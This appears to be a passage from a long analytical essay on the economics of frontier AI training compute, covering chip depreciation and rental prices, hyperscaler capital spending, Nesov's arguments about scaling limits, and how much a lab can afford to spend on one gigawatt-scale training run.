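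The cost of the most expensive runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, and Cottier and colleagues projected that it would reach $1 billion by the start of 2027. The systems now in place could support runs that cost more than that trend predicts. If OpenAI used the whole Abilene site for a run of three and a half months, the run would cost about $2 billion by the 2024 method, or $2.9 billion in rent at $12 billion per gigawatt a year. It is not publicly known whether any lab has used a whole gigawatt site for one run. A smaller run would be closer to the trend.

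The word "run" has also become less exact, because labs now spend large amounts of chip time on reinforcement learning after a model's first stage of training. If each stage took 2.3 months on 100,000 H100s, the two together would use about 350 million chip-hours, which would cost $700 million to $1 billion at $2–3 per chip-hour.

At the central price, a 5 GW system would cost its owner about $55 billion a year if the equipment lasted 5.5 years. A training run of three and a half months would cost about $16 billion, or 6% of the $250 billion needed to build the system.

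### Useful life in the accounts and at the frontier

All these annual figures depend on how long the chips keep bringing in revenue. Alphabet and Microsoft write off their servers over about six years. Meta uses 5.5 years for most of its servers and network equipment, according to its annual report, as cited in *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next* (Feeley, 2026). Meta lengthened the period in January 2025, which cut its depreciation for that year by $2.92 billion and raised its net income by $2.59 billion.

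Amazon raised its estimate of how long its data-centre equipment lasts from three years to four in 2020, according to SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025), and later to six. It has since cut the estimate to five because AI technology was changing faster, according to 李's *AI支出热潮是否正在埋下“贬值定时炸弹”？*, a Chinese financial news report from June 2026. At about the same time as that cut, Meta lengthened its estimate for similar equipment.

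The assumed lifespan of buildings is less contentious. Microsoft now depreciates its data centres over 25 years, although a 2024 Uptime Institute study, cited in ServerNews' *Microsoft увеличила срок службы ЦОД до 25 лет*, put their average life at 11.3 years. Extending the assumed life of a $12 billion building from 15 years to 25 lowers yearly depreciation by about $0.3 billion, while shortening that of $26 billion of equipment from six years to three would raise it by $4.3 billion.

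A system stays at the frontier for much less time than any of these companies assume its chips will last. On the trend since 2022, two years after a leading system opens, it is about a twelfth as fast as the newest one. If its chips were useful only for training the largest models, the owner would have to recover their cost in those two years, which would double the annual cost according to the table above.

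Colossus, which opened in Memphis in 2024, has already passed this point. By May 2026 SpaceX was training its next model, Grok 5, at Colossus 2 and renting some of its capacity at both sites to Anthropic, according to the share-sale prospectus quoted in Willison (2026). Colossus was at the frontier for less than two years, and SpaceX then rented out capacity there at $50 billion per gigawatt a year, several times what it would need to recover the cost. A system can therefore keep earning money long after it leaves the frontier, as long as somebody still wants the chips.

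### Rents and resale prices of older chips

Rents for Nvidia's H100, launched in 2022, fell and then partly recovered. Owners at first charged from $4.70 to more than $8 per hour, and could recover the cost in under a year and a half, according to Latent Space's *$2 H100s*. Supply then caught up, and by October 2025 the price on one-year contracts was down to $1.70. It rose to $2.35 by March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis, and Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA A100, H100 and B200 rental prices rise* reports that it later approached $3.

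The recovery surprised most of the industry. SemiAnalysis says that before late 2025, people expected H100 rents to drop sharply as Blackwell chips made computing cheaper. Instead, customers renewed H100 contracts at the same prices they had agreed to two or three years earlier. Some renewals run to 2028, when those chips will be about five years old. SemiAnalysis arranges some rentals, but it bases its index on a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers.

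Even the lowest rent covered a large owner's costs. Nesov's system costs a hyperscaler about $1.30 per chip-hour, including the building and a 9% return over 5.5 years. Running costs alone are about 15 cents per chip-hour, so the rent on an H100 would have to fall by more than 90% before switching it off saved money.

The oldest chips have done worse. Sarı, in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, tracks the prices that 75 cloud companies post.

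| Chips released | Median rent per hour, October 2024 | Median rent per hour, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 and later | $2.12 | $5.45 |
| 2020 to 2023 | $1.35 | $1.60 |
| earlier | $1.77 | $1.06 |

Posted prices can differ from what customers pay, and each median depends on which chips are on offer that month. But customers still rent chips that are at least seven years old, for 40% less than two years ago. Chips from 2020 to 2023 rent for slightly more in dollars than they did then, but for much less relative to the newest chips. The investor Tunguz treats that kind of gap as a sign of depreciation. The premium for a B200, a Blackwell chip, over the older H200 fell to $0.28 an hour in November 2025 and then rose to $1.80.

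Second-hand prices have also held up. An index published by Barkr, a dealer in used chips, adjusts for the mix of models sold and was at a record 118 in March 2026, up from 100 in July 2024. *AI Chip Lifespans*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, gives reasons to doubt that resale can support lives of five to six years. Anyone who buys used H100s also needs power, cooling and skilled staff, so the likely buyers are mostly the same companies as the likely sellers. In a glut, they would all want to sell at once. The index covers a period of shortage, so it doesn't show how prices would hold up in a glut.

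CITP also argued that once Blackwell was widely available, running H100s in data centres short of power would make no sense at any rental price, because newer chips could use the same electricity better. At mid-2026 prices, a gigawatt of H100s earns roughly $15.6 billion a year, assuming 1.4 kilowatts per chip and $2.50 an hour. A gigawatt of B200s, at about 2.06 kilowatts per chip and $5.50 an hour, earns roughly $23.4 billion. Switching would bring in $7.8 billion more a year, but the new equipment would cost $6.2 billion a year at Epoch AI's price and $8.1 billion at the central one. Keeping the H100s is therefore about as profitable as replacing them. That is a better result for the H100 than CITP expected, but it is far from guaranteeing that the chip will last until 2028. If new servers became cheaper, owners short of power would have reason to replace their H100s.

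Old chips also have to suit the work that remains. In early 2026, SemiAnalysis found that the newest racks were best for serving very large models, while H100s could still offer the best value for training. This is close to the reverse of the common assumption that old chips move from training to serving users, which needs less computing power from any single machine. The finding is good for labs that run many medium-sized experiments, but it makes it less certain that today's chips can later be used to serve users.

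### The dispute over reported profits

The investor Michael Burry accuses the big technology companies of overestimating how long their chips will last. Spreading the cost over too many years would understate depreciation now and overstate profit. In November 2025, Burry estimated that the companies would understate depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028, according to *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026).

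That averages $59 billion a year, about half of the roughly $116 billion of annual depreciation that 李 reports for Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, though their depreciation is growing quickly. The companies have raised their spending since Burry made the estimate, so the possible understatement is now larger. If the roughly $420–490 billion of equipment they are buying in 2026 lasts four years instead of six, they are understating its depreciation by $35–41 billion in each full year.

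A company that discovers such a mistake can correct it in two ways, neither of which changes the cash it has already spent. It can shorten the equipment's remaining life, as Amazon did, which raises depreciation in later years, or it can write the equipment down at once. After three years of a six-year life, $26 billion of equipment is still on the books at $13 billion, so an owner who replaced it then would have to write off the difference between $13 billion and the resale price.

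The companies reply that old chips still work and still bring in revenue. Satya Nadella said at a conference on November 18, 2026 that software can keep older hardware productive for longer. Microsoft has some evidence that software helps. It told investors that it had raised the output of its Copilot systems by more than 50% in one quarter, according to ServerNews. But better software speeds up new chips too, so it doesn't necessarily keep up the rental price of old ones. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in an October podcast that an H100 was worth more than it had been a year earlier, and that Meta would probably go on using its chips after fully writing them off. The rental data support his claim about the H100's value.

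Rajgopal thinks that the continued use of old chips doesn't prove that the accounting is right or that the investment earns enough. A chip can run for eight years and still have been a bad purchase if the price of renting it collapsed after three. He reconstructed Meta's chip fleet from public data, and he wants companies to publish enough for investors to check the accounting and the returns separately.

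Cottier and colleagues assumed a middle rate of decline, with chips losing 28% of their value a year. If so, chips are worth 52% of their price after two years, while a company depreciating them over six years still carries them at 67%. After five years, the figures are 20% and 17%. At that rate, the books overstate the chips' value during the first four years and are roughly right by the fifth. A company that buys more each year always has most of its equipment in those early years, so its profits would look too high for as long as its purchases kept growing.

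Rents have recently been higher than that path implies, but partly for reasons that may not last. SemiAnalysis attributes some of the rise to memory prices, which made new servers so expensive that some operators delayed their orders. MBI Deep Dives argues in *The Shape of Compute Curve* that rents for older chips would be much lower if coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code had not taken off in 2026, and asks whether equally large new uses will keep appearing.

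The chips that companies are buying now also need to bring in more revenue to recover their cost than the H100 did. At Bernstein's prices, a Vera Rubin chip must bring in about $4.60 for every hour of a 5.5-year life, compared with about $2.00 for a GB200 chip at Epoch AI's prices and $1.30 for an H100. If Vera Rubin is as fast as Nvidia advertises, its cost per calculation is still low enough to push down rents for earlier chips once Nvidia can supply it in quantity. Lenders are not relying on a sixth year of revenue. Those who financed Anthropic's TPU systems will be repaid by the end of the five-year lease if Anthropic keeps paying.

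## The argument from capital spending, premise by premise

If chips keep earning for five or six years, a company can put more into one training system than it could spare from a single year's budget. Nesov (2024), in *What o3 becomes by 2028*, used this idea to judge how large a system the hyperscalers could justify. The argument has four steps:

1. A hyperscaler spends $30–50 billion a year on capex.
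2. A 1 GW training system costs $30–50 billion, about one year's capex.
3. Data centres last about six years, so a better yardstick is some fraction of six years' capex, which comes to $200–300 billion.
4. A 5 GW system would cost $100–200 billion, which is too large a fraction without a stronger case for building it.

Nesov left open the possibility that someone would build a 5 GW system. The post appeared just after OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model that solved 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI had probably built o3 on a model trained with only 8 × 10²⁵ to 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so Nesov took its results as a sign that funding for much larger systems had become less speculative. He expected the 1 GW systems of 2026 to train models with about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, 250 times as much as OpenAI used for GPT-4. He thought scaling might slow before 2028 only if the companies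 were still unwilling to fund larger systems after seeing those models.

### Annual capex in 2024 and since

Nesov's range of $30–50 billion a year was already too low in December 2024. Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet each spent more than $50 billion in 2024, and only Meta, at $39 billion, was inside the range. The four averaged about $61 billion. The middle of the range, $40 billion, is roughly what all four together spent in 2017, according to *679 Milliarden Dollar für die KI*, a German stock-market report.

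Guidance for 2026 averages $180–185 billion per company, about 4.5 times the middle of Nesov's range. Estimates for 2027 are higher. The German report *2 Konzerne zahlen über 40 Prozent* (2026) cites CNBC for capex of more than $300 billion at Alphabet, and analysts expect $225–250 billion at Meta. The report also gives Morgan Stanley's forecast that the large cloud companies and specialist data-centre operators will invest about $1.66 trillion in 2027. Two companies account for over 40% of that, an average of more than $330 billion each.

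### Rerunning the sums with 2026 guidance

Nesov's cost estimate of $30–50 billion for a 1 GW system has held up much better. The low and central estimates for late 2026 are $38 billion and $50 billion, which put the cost of 5 GW at $190–250 billion.

The table compares these costs with each company's capex, using the midpoint where a company gives a range. It includes Oracle, which expects to spend $90–95 billion in its fiscal year ending May 2027, according to International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle*. The last row uses the midpoints of Nesov's 2024 ranges.

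| Company | Annual capex | 1 GW as a share of one year | 5 GW in years of capex | 5 GW as a share of six years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | 17–23% | 0.9–1.1 | 14–19% |
| Alphabet | $200 billion | 19–25% | 1.0–1.3 | 16–21% |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | 22–29% | 1.1–1.5 | 19–25% |
| Meta | $140 billion | 27–36% | 1.4–1.8 | 23–30% |
| Oracle | $92.5 billion | 41–54% | 2.1–2.7 | 34–45% |
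| Nesov's hyperscaler, 2024 | $40 billion | 100% | 3.8 | 60% |

At the bottom of Meta's range, $135 billion, the shares rise to 37% of one year's capex for 1 GW and 31% of six years' capex for 5 GW. Across the four largest spenders, 1 GW takes 17–37% of a year's capex, and 5 GW takes 10 to 22 months' worth. Over six years at the 2026 rate, a 5 GW system takes 14–31%, from $190 billion of Amazon's $1,320 billion to $250 billion of Meta's $810 billion. Nesov's own figures gave about 60%.

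The table overstates Amazon's position because AWS accounts for only about 65% of the company's capex. At that share AWS would get $143 billion, so 1 GW would take 27–35% of a year's capex and 5 GW would take 1.3–1.7 years, similar to Meta. The table understates Oracle's position because Oracle leases its buildings, so its capex would have to cover only the equipment. If equipment makes up about two thirds of the cost, as in Epoch AI's model of a 1 GW site, 5 GW would take Oracle 1.4–1.8 years.

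### Six years of spending, or two

The six-year yardstick has a sensible basis, because a company that spends the same amount every year on assets that last six years always owns six years' worth of them. It can then ask how much of that stock should be in one system. But buildings last much longer than six years, and a leading system stays at the frontier for only about two years.

At Epoch AI's proportions, a $250 billion system consists of about $171 billion of equipment and $79 billion of buildings, land and grid connections. If the buildings last 15 years and the equipment lasts six, the company has to spend about $34 billion a year to keep one such system in existence, or 15–25% of the 2026 capex of one of the four companies. If it instead replaces the equipment every two years to stay at the frontier, it has to spend about $91 billion a year, or 41–67%.

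Nesov later moved towards the two-year view. In the comments under *Slowdown After 2028*, he described a steady state in which one AI company gets a new 5 GW project every two years for $200 billion, including $140 billion for computing hardware. Once power and cooling requirements stopped changing much, the company could refit an old campus with new chips instead of building another, and the same spending might slowly take it to 10 GW in the 2030s.

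Two years is too short a useful life to assume for chips if their owner has other work for them after training. SpaceX rented out capacity at Colossus within two years of opening it. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have far more cloud customers than SpaceX, so their training budgets need to cover only the cost of the first part of the equipment's life. Meta has less experience renting out computers, so it would have to use more of its old chips for its own products.

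A flat six-year total also doesn't show how recent most of the spending is. Fitzgerald puts the total capex of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta over their entire history at just over $2 trillion. Six years at the 2026 rate would be about $4.4 trillion. The updated yardstick therefore depends on money that the companies have not yet spent and could decide not to. A 5 GW system would cost 38–50% of the average capex per company over that history.

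### How large a share is too large

Nesov does not say what fraction of six years' capex would be acceptable, but the post contains two reference points. He thought a training system of $5–10 billion, or 2–5% of his six-year total, was "not yet painful" for a hyperscaler in 2024. He thought $100–200 billion, at least a third of the total, was too much. Any limit between 5% and 33% fits both judgements. The updated figure for 5 GW, 14–31%, falls within that range, so the argument no longer shows whether a hyperscaler could afford a 5 GW system.

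The sites now under construction give a rough idea of how much of their capital spending companies will put into one site. By Epoch AI's estimates, Microsoft's Wisconsin site will cost $85.7 billion, which is about 8% of six years of Microsoft's capex at the 2026 rate. The same calculation gives about 6% for Amazon's New Carlisle site and about 7% for the first phase of Meta's Hyperion. A 5 GW system would take two to four times as large a share. Companies might accept more than 8%, because shortages of electricity and long construction times also limited the size of these sites.

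Nesov's *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (2026) replaces capital spending with computing capacity. It estimates how many gigawatts one leading lab will control each year and assigns about 30% of them to pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training a model. A lab with 10 GW at the end of 2027 would use 3 GW to pretrain a model for 2028. With 17 GW a year later, it would use 5 GW for a 2029 model.

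This rule is usable, but the 30% is an assumption. That share is at least possible. Anthropic spent at least 66% of its computing bill in the first half of 2026 on training, research and its own use of Claude, so a run that took 30% of the bill would have used almost half of what was left after serving customers. A 5 GW run at the end of 2028 would also need several linked sites.

### The 2025 version: costs that outgrow any budget

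*Slowdown After 2028* uses a trend in the cost of the largest systems instead of the comparison with one company's capex. Nesov measured speed in 16-bit operations and counted the whole cost of each system, not only its chips.

| Year | System | Operations per second | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about 24,000 A100 | 7.2 × 10¹⁸ | not given |
| 2024 | about 100,000 H100 | 1.0 × 10²⁰ | $4–5 billion |
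| 2026 | Abilene, 400,000–500,000 Blackwell | 1.1 × 10²¹ | $22–28 billion |
| 2028 | if the trend continues | 1.5 × 10²² | $140 billion |
| 2030 | if the trend continues | not given | $770 billion |

Between 2022 and 2026, the speed of training systems grew by a factor of about 160, or 3.55 a year. Between 2024 and 2026, their cost grew by a factor of 2.35 a year. The rest of the gain came from cheaper computing. An H100 system cost about $45,000 for every 10¹⁵ operations per second, and a Blackwell system costs about $22,000, so computing per dollar improved by a factor of 1.42 a year. Epoch AI's long-run estimate, which Nesov cites, is 1.39.

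Cottier and colleagues estimate that the GPT-4 hardware cost $800 million, which extends the cost trend back to 2022. From then to 2024, the cost grew to $4.5 billion, or by a factor of 2.37 a year, almost the same rate as in the next two years. Nesov's starting point for 2026 may be too low, though. Epoch AI puts the cost of Abilene at $31.2 billion, and at the same growth rate the cost would reach about $170 billion in 2028 and $950 billion in 2030.

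Nesov called $140 billion "borderline plausible". He thought $770 billion probably could not happen unless AI had by then become capable enough to justify it. If funding stops growing, computing speed will grow only as fast as computing per dollar improves, which is about 1.4 times a year instead of 3.55. A tenfold increase would then take almost seven years instead of less than two. The trend yields about a 2,000-fold increase from 2022 to 2028, and at the slower rate the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

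The conclusion applies only if AI has not become what Nesov calls a transformative commercial success by about 2029 and no new method makes training much more productive. Nesov said in the comments that he did not particularly expect this scenario but could not rule it out.

### Replies about margins, chip supply and fabs

One commenter pointed out that Nvidia's profit margins would probably shrink, which could cut the cost of data centres that use its chips by 30–60%. Nesov calculated the maximum saving. He estimated that a large H100 system costs about $49,000 per chip, including $33,800 for the server. If 90% of the server price were profit and all of it disappeared, the system would cost about 62% less. This saving equals 2.8 years of ordinary progress in computing per dollar, out of more than 22.

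He also argued that cheaper chips would not lower the spending limit. A company would still stop at about $140 billion, but would get a faster system. If margins fell before 2029, more of the growth would come before the slowdown, making the contrast with later growth sharper. In a later exchange he put Nvidia's margin at only about 25% of the cost of a data centre, close to Bernstein's 29%. At Bernstein's figure, removing the margin entirely would equal about one year of progress.

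Another commenter derived the trend from the supply of chips. Each year, chip speed per unit area grows by a factor of about 1.35, the total area of AI chips produced by 1.65, and the largest training run's share of the world's AI chips by 1.5. Together these give growth of about 3.3 times a year, close to Nesov's 3.55. The share cannot rise forever, and production will slow when AI chips have used up the spare capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips. The commenter expected growth of 1.56 times a year after that, the product of 1.3 from production and 1.2 from better hardware.

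Nesov objected that the world's supply of chips is a poor guide to how much one company can spend on one system. But he accepted that spending would not stay flat for two decades, and used the telecoms boom of around 2000 to estimate its growth. The largest projects of that boom cost $19–26 billion in 2025 dollars, and 25 years later a hyperscaler could afford about $80 billion a year, three to four times as much. If spending grew similarly after an AI bust, the largest AI companies of 2050 would spend about three times $140 billion, or $420 billion a year. A system that took two years of that spending would cost $840 billion.

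On that basis the two agreed on growth of about 1.55 times a year, which moves the second 2,000-fold increase from 2050 to about 2045. Nesov expected investment to fall sharply in the early 2030s and then grow faster from a lower level.

The $420 billion a year now looks far too low for 2050, because it is only 40% more than the $300 billion that Alphabet may spend in 2027.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* supports the commenter's point about the share of chips. It estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing capacity. That has let the labs' capacity grow faster than total production. Once they use most of the world's capacity, theirs can grow only as fast as the chip industry does, however much money they have.

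A third objection was that chip factories, or fabs, would run short of capacity around 2028 even if investors kept paying. There is plenty of money for new fabs. TSMC spent about $150 billion on capex over five years, according to *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, and Nvidia's 2025 earnings alone would cover the last three years of that spending. Time is a harder limit than money. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a major upgrade to an existing fab takes about two years. Key4biz cites a Moody's report that customers have already booked nearly all the memory for AI systems for 2027 and 2028.

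Epoch AI also argued that larger sites take longer to build, so scaling would slow even with unlimited funds. Its example was Meta's Hyperion, but it now projects that the site will pass 1.5 GW in January 2028, not in late 2029 or 2030 as it had expected. Still, Morgan Stanley said in July 2026 that data-centre construction times had lengthened to three years, according to TMTPost's *大摩：明年五大云厂资本开支1.2万亿美元、2028年1.4万亿美元，算力翻四倍* (2026).

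According to one reply, the slowdown could be worse because chip sales fund the growing research spending that improves chips. If sales stop growing, the gain in computing per dollar, now 1.4 times a year, could shrink too. Nesov agreed that the slowdown would be deeper if computing per dollar stopped improving, but noted that the trend had continued for decades even though it was always hard to predict what would sustain it next.

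A commenter expected that if growth in computing slowed sharply by 2029, AI progress would not be obviously slower until around 2031 or 2032. Labs take time to learn how to use much larger systems, and their algorithms would keep improving for a while on the computers they already had. The commenter guessed, with low confidence, that if labs stopped adding computers and staff, algorithmic progress would take two or three years to fall to half its previous rate.

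### $770 billion against current forecasts

Nesov's 2030 system would cost $770 billion, slightly more than Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together plan to spend on all their capital projects in 2026. That figure looked absurd in 2025, when those companies spent about $410 billion, but it looks less so given forecasts for 2028. TMTPost reports that Morgan Stanley expects Meta, Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and SpaceX to spend about $1.4 trillion that year, or $280 billion each on average. The system would take 55% of that total, or nearly three years of the average company's capital spending at that rate.

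A $770 billion system is now about as hard for Alphabet, the largest spender, to pay for as a 5 GW system, one generation earlier, was in 2024. The earlier system, at $150 billion, would have taken 47% of six years of capex at Alphabet's actual 2024 rate. At $300 billion a year, the $770 billion system would take 43%. If CNBC's figure is right, Alphabet's budget will have grown almost sixfold between 2024 and 2027.

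The new sums do not make a $770 billion system likely. If one company spent two years of its capex on the system, as Nesov supposed for 2050, it would need to spend $385 billion a year and build nothing else, so its cloud customers would get no new capacity for two years.

Nesov has also revised his projections. In his 2026 post, a lab uses 11 GW to pretrain a model for 2031. At $50 billion per gigawatt, that system would cost $550 billion. It would come a year later than the system he had thought could not happen, at about 70% of the price. Growth in pretraining compute still slows, from 15-fold between the 2026 and 2028 models, or nearly four times a year, to 11-fold over the next three years, or about 2.2 times a year. That is well above the 1.4 times a year in his 2025 post, because he had assumed then that the money would run out.

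### Growth in system cost and growth in capex

Past spending shows what a company can build without changing its plans. In 2026 that includes a 1 GW system, which takes a third of a year's capex or less at nearly all the largest companies, and they are building several. Past spending doesn't set an upper limit on what a company will build, because companies raise their budgets when they see evidence that AI pays. Capex tripled in two years, so any limit based on the 2024 total would have been too low.

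Growth rates give a firmer limit. On Nesov's trend, the cost of the largest system multiplies by 2.35 each year, while the capex of the four largest companies multiplied by about 1.7 each year between 2024 and 2026. The system's share of capex therefore grew by more than a third each year. Analysts expect capex to grow by about 40% in 2027 and by less than 10% in 2028. If capex kept growing at the 2028 rate, a system that took 20% of a company's annual capex would take all of it about two years later. Whatever share the companies accept, the cost of the largest system would soon have to grow no faster than capex.

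This may already be happening. Epoch AI's cost estimates run from $31.2 billion for Abilene, complete in late 2026, to $85.7 billion for Microsoft's Wisconsin site, due in May 2028. At the central price, the Wisconsin site would cost about $113 billion. If the gap between the sites is counted as two years, cost grows 1.7 to 1.9 times a year, about as fast as capex and well below 2.35 times. The comparison is rough because these are whole sites, and a lab may train on only part of one.

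Nesov predicted a slowdown at about this time, but we cannot tell from the spending figures whether money is the cause, because electricity and construction time would hold back a 5 GW campus even if its owner had unlimited funds. The companies are spending three times as much on computing as in 2024, mostly across many sites that can serve customers as well as train models. Morgan Stanley forecasts that the combined computing capacity of five companies will rise from about 30 GW in 2025 to about 120 GW in 2028. A 5 GW system would be about 4% of the 2028 total. On this evidence, the case for more computing has become much stronger since 2024, but the case for putting 5 GW into one machine has not strengthened as much.

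Another premise is that the owner's budget sets the limit, which fits Google and Meta better than OpenAI or Anthropic. Anthropic's own capex in the first half of 2026 would buy only about 10 MW at the central price. A lab that rents its computers is limited by the rent it can afford each year and how long suppliers and lenders will trust it to pay.

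## How much a lab can sensibly spend on one system

A lab that rents its computers has to sign the contract long before it knows what the next model will earn. In principle, it should keep raising the training budget until the last dollar adds one dollar of expected profit, meaning revenue minus the cost of serving users, before training costs. That profit is counted over the model's selling life, the period in which customers pay for that model instead of a newer or cheaper one.

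A simple formula shows what this rule implies. Suppose that profit depends on training spending C in this way:

profit = A × C^a

Here A is a constant, and a is the elasticity, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly profit responds to spending. At the best training budget, the last dollar spent adds exactly one dollar of profit, which happens when C = a × profit. If doubling the budget would raise profit by 20%, a is 0.26, and the best budget is 26% of the expected profit. If doubling it would raise profit by 50%, the share is about 58%.

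Labs don't publish estimates of a, but we can work out from Anthropic's accounts how large it would have to be to justify the company's spending. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion in the first half of 2026 on computing for training, research and its own use of Claude. After serving costs, partner fees and marketing, it kept 66% of its $16.3 billion revenue, or about $10.8 billion. If its next models earned only that much, the spending would make sense only if doubling it raised profit by almost half. If they earned three times as much, a 14% gain from doubling would be enough. How much a lab can sensibly spend therefore depends heavily on how fast it expects its market to grow.

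### Each model as a separate company

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that a lab can lose money even when each of its models is a good investment. *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* (2026) quotes an example he gave in a conversation with John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe. In his round numbers, each model costs ten times as much as the last and earns twice its training cost in the following year.

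| Year | Spending on the next model | Revenue from the last model | Company's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $0.1 billion | none | −$0.1 billion |
| 2024 | $1 billion | $0.2 billion | −$0.8 billion |
| 2025 | $10 billion | $2 billion | −$8 billion |

In Amodei's example, the company's losses grow every year, although each released model earns twice what it cost to train. He left out the cost of serving users.

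More generally, if each model earns m times its training cost and costs g times as much as the one before, a year's revenue covers m/g of that year's training bill. In Amodei's example that is 2/10, or 20%. The company starts to make money once g falls below m. Amodei described two ways cost growth could slow. Models could reach a size that labs can't exceed, leaving a large and very profitable business. Or models could stop improving, and the lab would lose what it had spent on the last one.

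If the third model in the example failed, the company would lose the $10 billion it cost, about nine times the $1.1 billion combined profit from the first two. A lab can lose money even if its past models were good investments, but it still has to judge the next model separately.

Anthropic has recently done much better than Amodei's example. In the first half of 2026 it had $10.8 billion left after serving costs, partner fees and marketing, up to nine times what it had spent on training, research and internal use a year earlier. That spending grew only about fivefold over the year, so revenue covered it, and the company came close to breaking even. The ratio of nine is generous because it leaves out researchers' pay and the late-2025 spending that also went into models sold in early 2026.

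### When revenue comes late

Buying too much computing can ruin a lab even if the revenue it forecast eventually arrives. Anthropic books most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). Suppose a lab plans to spend 60% of its revenue on computing, and the revenue arrives a year later than planned. Computing then takes 90% of what the lab actually earns if it expected revenue to grow by half each year, 120% if it expected revenue to double, and 180% if it expected revenue to triple.

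Amodei has criticised rivals for taking this risk. At a *New York Times* conference in December 2025, he said some companies were "YOLO-ing" (gambling recklessly) and that they "pull the risk dial too far", according to *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. In February 2026, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Anthropic was spending somewhat less than some of its rivals.

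A lab can protect itself by limiting its commitments to what it could pay in a bad year:

commitments ≤ low revenue × (1 − other costs as a share of revenue) + cash in hand

Anthropic's costs other than computing were about a third of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, not counting a one-off donation charge. Suppose a lab with the same ratio commits to $180 billion of computing because it expects $300 billion of revenue. If it earns only $100 billion, it has $67 billion left for computing and must find another $113 billion. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, enough to cover the shortfall for one such year but not two.

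Anthropic has since had to pay extra because it bought too little computing capacity. Customers wanted more of Claude than its chips could supply, so in the third quarter it spent $5.0 billion on short-term capacity, which its amended prospectus describes as costing "significantly more" than long contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). If Anthropic paid SpaceX's price of about $50 billion per gigawatt a year for all of it, the same capacity would have cost about $1.2 billion at the usual long-term rent. Buying too little would then have cost Anthropic up to $3.8 billion in three months, plus the sales it could not make. That is painful but doesn't threaten the company's survival, as a shortfall of $113 billion would.

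### A budget in gigawatts

A lab's income sets a rough limit on its largest training run:

largest run in GW = f × (s × revenue + outside money) / annual cost per GW

In this formula, s is the share of revenue the lab spends on computing, and f is the share of its computing capacity that the run uses while it lasts. Outside money is what the lab spends on computing in a year from investors' funds or its own borrowing. The annual cost is the rent for a gigawatt, $10–15 billion a year on long contracts.

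Suppose a lab spends 60% of its revenue on computing (s), can use one third of its fleet for a single run (f), pays rent of $12 billion per GW per year and has no outside money. With $100 billion of revenue, it spends $60 billion a year on computing. That pays for 5 GW, of which 1.7 GW can work on one run. A 5 GW run needs a 15 GW fleet, which costs $180 billion a year and so requires about $300 billion of revenue.

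The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Revenue needed for a 5 GW run |
|---|---|
| s = 60%, f = one third, $12 billion per gigawatt | $300 billion |
| The run uses half of the lab's capacity | $200 billion |
| The run uses a quarter of the lab's capacity | $400 billion |
| The lab spends 80% of its revenue on computing | $225 billion |
| Rent is $10 billion per gigawatt | $250 billion |
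| Rent is $15 billion per gigawatt | $375 billion |
| The lab adds $50 billion a year of outside money | $217 billion |

At this rent, the run itself costs $17.5 billion for 5 GW over three and a half months, about a tenth of the $180 billion the lab pays for its fleet each year.

### How much of a lab's computing one run can use

In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) put final training runs, the ones that produce released models, at 9.6% of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024. The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

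Denain and Wu tested whether OpenAI was unusual by studying two Chinese labs, MiniMax and Z.ai, which published their research computing bills when they sold shares in Hong Kong. They estimated the FLOP behind each released model and converted it to dollars, assuming that a chip costs $1.50–3.00 an hour and reaches 15–35% of its peak speed in pretraining. They matched each period's spending to the models released one quarter later. By their estimate, final training runs made up 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million research computing bill and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million bill. MiniMax's share is uncertain because about 40% of its training cost comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share would be about 12%.

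These percentages are lower than f because they measure a share of a year's spending, while f is the share of chips in use during the run. A run that takes a third of the fleet for three months uses only a twelfth of the year's capacity. The two measures are related as follows:

f = final runs' share of research spending × research share of all computing × 12 / length of run in months

Anthropic's share for training, research and internal use in early 2026 was at least 66%. Applying that share to the other labs and assuming one three-month run a year gives an f of about 25% for OpenAI, 32% for Z.ai and 60% for MiniMax. These are upper estimates for the largest run, because every lab released several models. If Hailuo 02 was MiniMax's largest run, MiniMax's f falls to about 24%. An f of one third is therefore at the high end of the evidence, and a quarter is just as reasonable. Using 10% in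 the budget formula would be a mistake and would make a 5 GW run appear to need $1 trillion of revenue.

Experiments also waste more chip time than final runs, because chips sit idle between jobs and while engineers fix faults. Final runs therefore account for a larger share of a lab's calculations than of its spending.

Nesov's 2026 forecast puts pretraining at about 30% of a leading lab's capacity, which implies a similar f. The last column applies the budget formula to the lab's whole fleet.

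| Model released in | Lab's capacity a year earlier | Used for pretraining | Share | Revenue to pay for the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1–2 GW | 0.3 GW | 15–30% | $20–40 billion |
| 2027 | 3–4 GW | 1 GW | 25–33% | $60–80 billion |
| 2028 | 10 GW | 3 GW | 30% | $200 billion |
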